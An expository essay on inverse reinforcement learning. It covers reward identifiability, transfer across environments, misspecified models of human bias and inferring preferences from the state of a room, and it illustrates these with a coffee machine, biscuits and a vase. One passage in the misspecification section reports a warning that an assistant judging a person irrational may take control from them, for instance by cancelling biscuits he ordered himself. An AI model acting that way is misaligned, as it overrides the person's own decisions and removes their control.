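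A "do nothing" option on the old machine would have prevented this, because an empty cup could then have stayed empty or become either drink, which would have linked all three states. Fu and colleagues mention a general version of this remedy, which is to make it possible to stay in any state.

In simulated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL restricted to state-only rewards recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new dynamics. With action-dependent rewards, AIRL did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new dynamics. In a maze where the researchers moved a wall between training and testing, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The others had learned to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

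In the hardest test, a four-legged simulated robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the learned state-only reward, the robot found a new way of moving, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, and scored an average of 130.3 over five runs. A policy copied by an adversarial imitation method scored $-58.8$, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The copied policy failed completely on the altered robot. The learned reward transferred, but still led to a much lower score than the true reward.

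Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that several later studies found poor transfer with AIRL and blamed the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang and colleagues propose another condition, on the rank of $P - I$, where $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state when the expert acts. They use random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always satisfy it. They therefore attribute the failures to unstable training, and recommend one reinforcement learning algorithm for learning the reward and another for using it. Training may well be part of the problem, but Ben's machine seems to be a counterexample to the rank condition, since it satisfies the condition and still allows the reward that leaves his cup empty.

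The more basic objection is that people do care about actions. If the right-hand button really does stick, Ben's reward includes the effort of pressing it, which a state-only reward can represent only if the designer adds that effort to the state. Luo and colleagues consider the assumption too strict for many environments. Their alternative allows rewards on actions but first compresses the state and the action into codes that carry as little information as possible about the next state, which leaves the learner little to use for shaping. They also average over discriminators from throughout training, because the final one may no longer score poor behaviour correctly and could mislead a policy that starts from scratch. They report better transfer than earlier adversarial methods on four simulated robot tasks. It is less clear how this compression affects a preference that concerns what an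 action leads to.

### Watching someone under different dynamics

The other remedy is to collect data that can distinguish a preference for tea from a preference for the left button, which the first set of mornings could not do. Suppose the robot watches Ben for another 100 mornings after the rewiring. The predicted log-odds of a left press are now $1.8c - 0.99$. If he presses right on 73% of mornings, $c$ is 0 and he wants tea. If he still presses left on 73% of mornings, $c$ is 1.1 and he prefers the left button itself. If he presses each button half the time, he cares equally about the tea and the button.

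Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Take two people with the same reward, or one person at two times, acting under different dynamics or with different discount factors. If the two environments are different enough, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Paul Rolland and colleagues, studies the same set-up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state its condition, for two environments with a common discount factor, as

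$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2n - 1.$$

$P^0$ and $P^1$ are the two sets of transition probabilities, and $E$ copies each state's value to all the actions available there. The columns of $E - \gamma P$ span all the shaping changes that are undetectable in one environment. The condition requires that the only such change the two environments share is adding a constant everywhere.

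For Ben's machine before and after the rewiring, the rank is 4, but the condition requires 5. The rank falls short because the cup alternates between empty and full under both wirings, so the learner can't infer the value of an empty cup from either. Adding a second environment may therefore not resolve every ambiguity, and here the learner would still need a machine with a "do nothing" option.

Different discount factors can help tell these rewards apart because they change how much a person cares about what comes next. If Ben's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and he liked the tea, he would press left on only 63% of mornings, because the tea is one step away. If he liked the button, he would still press left on 73%. But nobody can set a person's discount factor to a known value.

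A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment may be enough if the task ends at a fixed time, the reward is the same at every step, and the learner knows what the final state is worth. On Ben's last press before a fire drill, when he has no time left to drink anything, a love of tea gives him no reason to prefer the left button. The result also needs conditions on which states the person can reach and how varied the effects of the actions are. When the dynamics are deterministic, it is enough that the person can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state from it.

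### How different the environments have to be

These theorems assume the learner knows each policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless as a pair.

Suppose that instead of swapping the wires, the technician leaves a fault that gives the wrong drink 5% of the time. The log-odds of a left press become $0.891 + 0.09c$, so perfect knowledge of Ben's new policy would still determine $c$. But $c$ is much harder to estimate from a limited number of mornings. If we treat the earlier estimate of 0.99 as exact, 100 mornings after the full swap give $c$ with a standard error of about 0.13. With the fault, the standard error is about 2.4, which is larger than the whole range of possible values, 0 to 1.1. It would take nearly 40,000 mornings with the fault to estimate $c$ as precisely as 100 mornings after the full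 swap.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a starker example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The actions have no effect in the first environment, and in the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero. Yet the exact opposite of the true reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where the actions do matter, using this reversed reward produces a loss of about 4.81.

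They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with *principal angles*. Each environment's undetectable shaping changes form a subspace, a sort of plane with as many dimensions as there are states. To find the principal angles between two such planes, take the pair of directions, one from each, that are closest together, and measure the angle between them. Then repeat among the directions perpendicular to those already used. The first angle is always zero, because both planes contain the constant change. The second angle, $\theta_2$, shows how close the environments come to sharing another undetectable change. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment with the same states and actions, the loss is at most

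$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend mainly on how the model represents randomness in the expert's choices. When $\theta_2$ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They also give a guarantee for a learner with only one past environment, such as a robot that has seen only Ana's old kitchen. The reward transfers approximately to environments close to the original, where closeness depends on the *largest* principal angle being small. So it helps if the past environments differ a lot from each other or, failing that, if the new one differs very little from the old.

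To test the two-expert theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour simulated agents crossing a grid in the wind. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each gave between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and widened the angle $\theta_2$. As the theorem predicts, rewards learned under stronger winds worked better in two new environments, a grid with a south wind and a windless grid with shuffled controls.

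The bound is too loose for practical use. With the standard entropy term, its constant grows exponentially with the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and according to the paper, guaranteeing a reasonable loss requires a very small $\hat\varepsilon$. Transfer also generally becomes harder as the expert's choices become less random.

### Choosing which environment to watch

Demonstrations take an expert's time, so it makes sense to collect them in the environments where the learner can learn the most. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick from a fixed set of environments, watch the expert there, and pick again. Their method is meant for cases where changing the environment is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time, such as a robotics lab that can vary the weight or friction of the objects its robot handles.

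They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. For each environment $P$, they calculate a matrix $H_P$ that measures how strongly the expert's best policy there responds to small changes in $\theta$. If changing $\theta$ in some direction has no effect on the policy, no number of demonstrations in $P$ can reveal the component of $\theta$ in that direction. The remaining directions make up the *identifiable subspace* of $P$. The vector $c$ lies outside this subspace for Ben's original machine but inside it for the two wirings together.

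After $k$ rounds, the learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has watched to get $H_k$, the information collected so far. It then scores each available environment by

$$g_k(P) = \big\| H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \big\|,$$

using a generalised inverse where $H_k$ has none. The score is high when $P$ would reveal a lot about directions that the existing data say little about. Those are also the directions in which an error in the reward would do the most damage in $P$, so the environment with the worst guarantee is the most useful one to watch next. Because the score depends on the unknown $\theta$, the learner first goes through the environments in rotation until it has a rough estimate.

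Their main result for transfer bounds the loss in any environment $P$, including ones outside the set. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss is of the order of

$$\underbrace{\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}}_{\text{shrinks with data}} \;+\; \underbrace{g_\perp(P)\, B_\theta^2}_{\text{bias}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. In the first term, $d_U$ is the number of directions that the available environments can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ also accounts for the noise in the demonstrations. In the second, $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much good behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveal. This bias doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. It is zero for the environments in the set, and the only way to reduce it elsewhere is to have a better set. A robot that has seen only Ben's original wiring faces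 a large bias on the swapped machine, whether it has watched 100 mornings or 100,000.

The first term doesn't depend on the number of environments in the set, unlike the corresponding guarantee for simple rotation. This favours the active method when there are more environments than identifiable directions. The random-environment experiments used a set of only 10 environments, with up to 100 directions to learn, so the theory doesn't really predict the active method's advantage observed there.

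Those experiments used four kinds of environment set and averaged results over 20 runs. When all ten environments revealed the same things, every method did about equally well, including copying instead of learning a reward. As the sets became more varied, the methods that learned from one environment stopped improving, as the bias term implies. In the uneven set, the active learner concentrated on a few environments that transferred well to the others and on one that resembled none of them.

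The active results in the earlier table came from a version that skips the initial rotation, which the theorems don't cover. The full two-phase method did slightly worse in unseen environments, scoring 2.93 in the even set and 13.63 in the uneven one. An earlier method for designing environments, by Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, scored 3.32 and 16.52. Choosing environments clearly beat simple rotation in the uneven set but made hardly any difference in the even one.

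The second set of experiments used 100 mazes, each with 49 states, 5 actions and a different layout of walls. The expert earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Without the initial rotation, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to match simple rotation with 100. The two-phase version, which used rotation for a third of its demonstrations, caught up after about 60.

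The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In a solvable maze, the learner can't tell whether the expert likes the goal or the squares on the way to it. An expert who can't reach any goal but has room to move around acts at random, which shows that none of the ordinary squares is worth more than another and rules out the second explanation. The equivalent test for Ben's machine is to have both buttons dispense plain water. A tea lover would press them equally often, while somebody who liked the left button would keep pressing it.

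But this relies on an expert who acts exactly as the model predicts when nothing is at stake. A real person in a blocked maze might search for a way out, stand still, or walk back to where they came in, and the learner would interpret any of these as a preference for certain squares. All the experts in these experiments are simulated, and the main theorems assume that the expert follows the soft policy at a known temperature. Villin and colleagues extend the results to experts who deviate from it, with an extra error proportional to the deviation. The environments are also small enough to list every state, the rewards are linear, and the learner has to compute an optimal policy for every environment in which it has watched the expert. In many cases nobody can choose the environments, as when a robot learns where the mugs go by watching Ana in her own kitchen.

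### Transfer from a single past environment

A learner with data from only one past environment has to choose among the rewards that fit. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an *anchor*, a convention that fixes one number in every state, such as by giving a particular action zero reward. They study how errors carry over to the new environment once a convention is chosen, and say they aren't resolving the ambiguity itself.

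The choice of convention can matter more than any of those errors. On Ben's machine, suppose the researcher sets the reward for pressing the right button to zero in every state. The reward for having tea in the cup must then be zero too, because it is the same whichever button Ben presses. The only reward left that fits is $c = 1.1$, "pressing left is good", which fails when the wires change. A convention like this gives the right answer in a new environment only if it is true of the person, or close to true.

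Given a correct anchor, Hao and colleagues compare two procedures. The modular procedure estimates the reward from the old environment and then plans in the new one. The coupled procedure solves both problems together, which removes the direct effect of imperfectly fitting the old data. They tested both on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new environment. At the lowest temperature, the coupled procedure cut the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Most of the error it removed evidently had little effect on which treatment looked best, so the gain was small for someone who only needs good decisions.

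Another option is to keep all the rewards that fit and look for a choice that works across them. Villin and colleagues cite two papers by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli that select rewards to be robust to the remaining ambiguity. The 2025 paper uses reward centroids, where a centroid is the average position of a set. The 2026 paper covers robustness when the data only partly determine the reward.

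Ben's machine is a hard case for any such rule. If $c$ could be anything from 0 to 1.1, its average is 0.55, and at that value the robot is indifferent between the buttons. Guarding against the worst case doesn't help either, because either button could leave Ben 0.99 worse off on a given morning. To break the tie, the robot needs information that isn't in the record of his 100 mornings, such as an answer from Ben or the background knowledge that people usually press buttons on a drinks machine because they want the drink.

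## Mistaken assumptions about how people choose

Ben's colleagues leave biscuits on his desk, and he has eaten some on 73 of the last 100 afternoons. An assistant that has seen this record is filling in his grocery order for next week and has to decide whether he would want biscuits in it.

With the temperature at one, the Boltzmann model gives eating the biscuits a value of about 1, so the assistant orders some. But suppose the biscuits give Ben 3 points of pleasure at once and 4 points of regret the next day, and he divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. At his desk, eating them is worth $3 - 4/2 = 1$, so this account also predicts that he eats them on 73% of afternoons. If the order arrives in a week, the pleasure is seven days away and the regret eight, so the biscuits are worth $3/8 - 4/9 \approx -0.07$ and he would slightly rather leave them out. Without discounting,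 they are worth $-1$.

Liking and temptation explain the record equally well but lead to different conclusions about the order. In the previous section, the competing rewards all shared the same correct model of choice, but here that model is in doubt. An assistant that uses only the first model gets no warning, because its predictions about the desk stay accurate. This is a case of *misspecification*, a false assumption in the model that links a person's preferences to their behaviour.

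### Good predictions from the wrong values

In an essay on IRL with misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error about how the tasks lead to the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then pick the wrong values. The right model should arguably predict the details better, such as how a student revises for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable but not reassuring, because linguists wrongly expected models built on sentence structure to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words.

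They also simulated a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it is tedious and loses her 1 point, while finishing it earns her an unknown reward $R$, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. The first learner modelled her as acting optimally apart from random noise. After she had put the work off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of $R$ returned roughly to its starting value. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

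A learner can also infer the wrong preferences if it ignores false beliefs and forgetfulness. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that they enjoy resetting it.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

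A learner can allow for such errors if its model of choice includes them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, the pattern in the biscuit example. A hyperbolic discounter might take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the \$100.

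The value of an action in their model depends on its delay $d$, counted from the moment of planning:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

The constant $k$ sets how steeply the person discounts. Their choices are Boltzmann-rational, with $Q_0$ as the value of each action. The person also has to predict their next action, $a'$. A *Naive* agent predicts it using the delay $d+1$, as if their later self will weigh things the way they do now. A *Sophisticated* agent uses a delay of zero, which is the delay their later self will actually use.

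The test setting is a *gridworld*, a small map that an agent crosses one square at a time. This one has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can tempt a nearby agent even when it is the worse choice overall. A Naive agent who prefers the café sets out on the shortest route there, but it passes a donut shop and the agent goes in for a donut instead. A Sophisticated agent with similar preferences foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it.

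The learner is given only the route. It considers combinations of rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of agent, starts with all of them equally likely, and computes a posterior over the combinations. From the Naive route it infers that the agent either chose very randomly or gave in to temptation. If the agent gave in, the café must be worth more to it than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out for the café, but not so much more that it could have walked past the donut shop. If the noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the agent may also have gone that way because it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

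In one case with three episodes, the agent eats donuts twice and reaches the café once. A learner whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. When 120 subjects knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had usually gone to the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of one route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the other. Another test had 71 subjects without that background write their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the model's top three. In this test, false beliefs and a simple preference for one donut branch scored above time inconsistency. In the three-episode case, 54% of 50 subjects thought that the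 agent preferred the café, close to the model's 59%.

The last result has a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split among the subjects. It still counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one. The comparison also can't show that either the subjects or the model were right, because the agent on the map has no real preferences to check their answers against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

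Tan, Mann and colleagues model a different limitation in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, so a learner can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. But in all these models, researchers decide in advance which kinds of error a person can make, and Ben may make others.

### Unlimited data about one person

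The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that it is hard for a learner to discover the errors itself from data, even under ideal conditions. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers the problem wide open.

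Ben's table would contain what he does at his desk, what he would order for next week, and what he would say if asked about biscuits. Every entry would be correct, but the table would not show which behaviour was a mistake. He may eat the biscuits out of weakness, in which case the grocery order shows what he wants. Or what he eats at his desk may show what he enjoys, while he orders groceries as the person he would like to be.

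Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only gets us as far as imitating them, so the usual approach of making a model more accurate isn't enough to do better than the person. To do better, an AI system also needs a model of the person's errors to tell it which parts of their behaviour to discard. This error model therefore largely determines what the system does. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing their behaviour in full. Cognitive science might even show that the question of how they depart from it has no well-defined answer.

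Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. The exception doesn't cover designing a city. Grocery shopping probably falls in between, since a simple model is good enough for Ben's choice of washing powder but not for his choice of biscuits.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this worry into a mathematical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They connect a person's reward $R$ to their behaviour with a *planner* $p$, a function that takes $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with Ben if $p(R)$ is his policy $\pi$.

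Any reward forms a compatible pair with at least one planner, namely the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever its input. Three compatible pairs are especially simple.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what Ben would do |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what Ben would do |
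| Indifferent: behaves like Ben whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, because nothing matters |

Watching Ben in more environments helped when the learner knew how he chooses, but it doesn't help here because $\pi$ already specifies what he would do in every situation, and all three pairs reproduce $\pi$.

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, but the same rule doesn't reliably rule out the odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose we have a program for the pair we would consider correct, with Ben's real wants and his real weaknesses. A few more lines apply the planner to the reward and give his policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. From the policy, a few more lines give any pair in the table. For the indifferent one, the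 program wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input, then attaches a reward of zero. The same argument works from any compatible pair, including the simplest, so the three odd pairs are always close to the minimum complexity.

A second argument concerns the sign of the reward. Reversing the sign of every number in the correct pair's reward, and having the planner reverse them back before it does anything else, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program barely longer. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ben wants the things in his reward function or wants to avoid them.

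Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a version of the result still holds if the measure also counts running time. If the measure instead requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, they expect someone could build odd pairs that meet that requirement too.

The argument covers only "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations like the reversal above are short. The length of a program depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is much more complex than the odd ones. They support this with evidence about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for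 wine. A correct planner would have to get such details right. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a learner that relies only on observed behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations. It leaves open how well a learner could do with a few modest assumptions about people. They say there is no reason to despair, since there is a lot of room between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming almost nothing.

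### How much error the standard models tolerate

The model of choice may only have to be roughly right, a possibility Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied in several papers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they ask when a learner that assumes the wrong model of choice still infers a reward with the same best policies as the true one, or, more strictly, a reward that ranks all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data and an unchanged environment.

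| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

(The Boltzmann model in this table values each action as if the person will act optimally afterwards. The maximum causal entropy model allows for their later randomness as well.)

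The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error of the three. It can be wrong about how often Ben makes mistakes and what kind he makes, as long as he chooses the best option more often than any other. If temptation explains the biscuits, he doesn't meet this condition, because he usually makes the choice he regrets.

A wrong temperature is harmless if the learner infers every reward from the same person's choices, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The temperature did determine whether Ben's robot should go to the shop for tea, because the penalty for the trip was on a scale that someone else had set.

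None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies in a given environment and scaling both rewards to the same size. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. They prove that if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards holds for all rewards. This doesn't support, as a general guarantee, their 2022 view that a small error in either would presumably lead to a similar ranking.

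For example, suppose Ben can make an effort today, worth −99 to him, for a benefit of 99.5 tomorrow, and his discount factor is 0.99. These large amounts almost cancel, leaving the offer worth $0.99 \times 99.5 - 99 \approx -0.5$, so he usually declines. A learner that is given the effort's value but assumes a factor of 0.98 infers a benefit of about 100.5 from how often he accepts. An assistant that then plans with this estimate and the correct factor values the offer at about $+0.5$ and accepts it on his behalf. With amounts of around 1, the same mistake would have moved the estimate by only about 0.01.

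Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. If Ben values tea 0.01 more than coffee, he presses the tea button on 50.25% of mornings, and if he values it 0.01 less, he presses it on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as the scale allows and still produce nearly identical policies.

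The practical risk may be smaller than these theorems suggest. Someone who is almost indifferent between tea and coffee loses very little when the robot gets it wrong, but the measure rescales the rewards and counts this as a complete reversal. The theorems also describe the worst case over a very wide set of rewards and don't establish how often such rewards occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid some of the results, provided that it still contains the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues that used many models of bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. So it seems worth making the model of choice more accurate, even though no imperfect model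 comes with a general guarantee.

### Where the missing information could come from

If behaviour and simplicity don't determine what someone wants, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable reward or as approximately rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these, because we constantly judge each other's wants and weaknesses and often agree. The gridworld learner has a built-in assumption that the undiscounted reward represents what the agent wants and that discounting is a bias. This is why it can infer that the agent prefers the café, even after seeing two visits to the donut shop.

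For the biscuits, the assumption might be that choices Ben makes a week ahead count for more than choices he makes with the biscuits within reach. This would settle whether to include them in the grocery order, but no observation of Ben could confirm it, so somebody has to decide that it applies to him. That decision also affects how far the assistant may go in overriding his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system which tries to satisfy an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from them. An assistant that treats Ben as weak-willed might cancel biscuits he has just ordered himself.

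Another approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks in which the goal is known. If we know Ben is trying to find the quickest way out of a building, we can learn about his planner from any detour he takes. The learner can then hold the planner fixed and infer his reward in other tasks. This avoids the impossibility result because the researchers supply the reward in the first set of tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. The approach also relies on the person making the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks, and Ben's route out of a building is unlikely to reveal much about how he behaves when there are biscuits nearby, though it may reveal how far ahead he plans.

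The learner could also look at how a person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's confidence, we could tell which reward she has.

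In a computer program, the variable names might reveal this, but only if they are accurate. A human brain has no such labels, so someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Asking the person is much easier, but their answer is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes it. When Ben says he doesn't want biscuits next week, the assistant still has to assume he is sincere and knows what he wants. That is a normative assumption too, although most people would accept it more readily than a theory of his weaknesses.

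## Inferring preferences from the state people leave behind

All the methods so far start from a record of a person's actions. A robot that has just arrived in a home has no such record, but it can see the results of years of actions. Ana's robot found olive oil next to her hob and a dusty fondue set on top of the fridge before it had watched her do anything.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm for inferring preferences from this kind of evidence in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that by the time a robot starts work in a home, its residents have already arranged it to suit themselves. The evidence is especially useful for inferring wishes people don't think to mention. If Ana asks the robot to fetch a parcel from the hall, she won't add that it should leave the vase standing and keep oil off the carpet. In *Learning preferences by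 looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain that people forget to specify such wishes because they are so used to having them met.

### The unbroken vase

Suppose the vase stands on the floor of Ana's hall, and the robot has to infer whether she cares about it. There are two equally convenient ways through the hall, one of which knocks the vase over. If Ana cares about the vase, she never takes that route. If she is indifferent, then under the Boltzmann model she takes each route half the time.

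Say she has walked through five times. An indifferent Ana would have left the vase intact with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, and a careful Ana would have done so for certain. If the robot began by thinking the two equally likely, it now believes that

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/32} = \frac{32}{33} \approx 0.97.$$

If nobody has been near the vase, it would be intact either way. Both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at one half.

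Usually the robot won't know which of these happened. Suppose it assigns probability $\frac12$ to Ana having walked through the hall five times and $\frac12$ to her having always used the back door. An indifferent Ana would then leave the vase intact with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac1{32} + \frac12 \cdot 1 = \frac{33}{64}$. The probability that she cares is therefore $64/97$, or about 0.66. The robot gets this number by averaging over the histories that could have led to what it sees.

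The same reasoning shows which features of a room are informative about preferences. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, because that takes no effort, so a robot shouldn't conclude from a dusty vase that somebody likes dust. An intact vase in a busy hall is more informative, because keeping it intact takes effort that few reward functions would lead a person to make.

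### Summing over histories

The algorithm of Shah and colleagues is called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP). It assumes that a person acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived and left the state $s_0$. A history $\tau$ lists the states and actions of those steps. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights $\theta$, and the person follows the maximum causal entropy policy $\pi_\theta$ for that reward. The likelihood of the observed state is

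$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of one complete history, which is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of every choice and effect in it. The robot has to know the dynamics $P$, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish what the person did from what would have happened anyway.

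To find the best weights, RLSP starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

For each possible history, the algorithm computes the adjustment that ordinary IRL would make from that history, which is roughly the features that occurred minus the features the model predicted. It then averages these adjustments, giving more weight to histories that are more probable given the observed state and the current reward estimate. Each update to the estimate changes these probabilities, so the algorithm has to recompute them.

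In the vase example, suppose the weight on breakage starts at zero and we count breakage only in the final state. No history that fits the evidence contains a broken vase, but a person with a weight of zero would have broken it with probability 31/32. The adjustment is $0 - 31/32$, so the weight falls below zero. The expected breakage then drops, and the adjustments get smaller. They never reach zero, because a heavier penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. A prior that favours small weights stops the penalty from growing forever, and Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior in their experiments. If Ana never went near the vase, the expected breakage is also zero, so the weight doesn't change.

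The number of histories grows exponentially with $T$. RLSP therefore uses dynamic programming to compute the sum one time step at a time instead of listing every history, but the environment must still be small enough to list every state.

### Tests against simpler rules

The inferred reward tends to be highest in the state the person left, so a robot that maximised only this reward would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot an explicit reward for its task. This explicit reward left out something the person cared about, and the robot maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards.

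The researchers compared RLSP with three simpler robots in small gridworlds. The first only followed its instructions. The second also received a penalty for any change in the features of the room. The third used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. For every method, they tuned the balance between the task and the inferred reward or penalty.

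| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
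| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first test, the robot has to reach a purple door, and the shortest route runs over a vase. Any one of the three additions makes it go around the vase.

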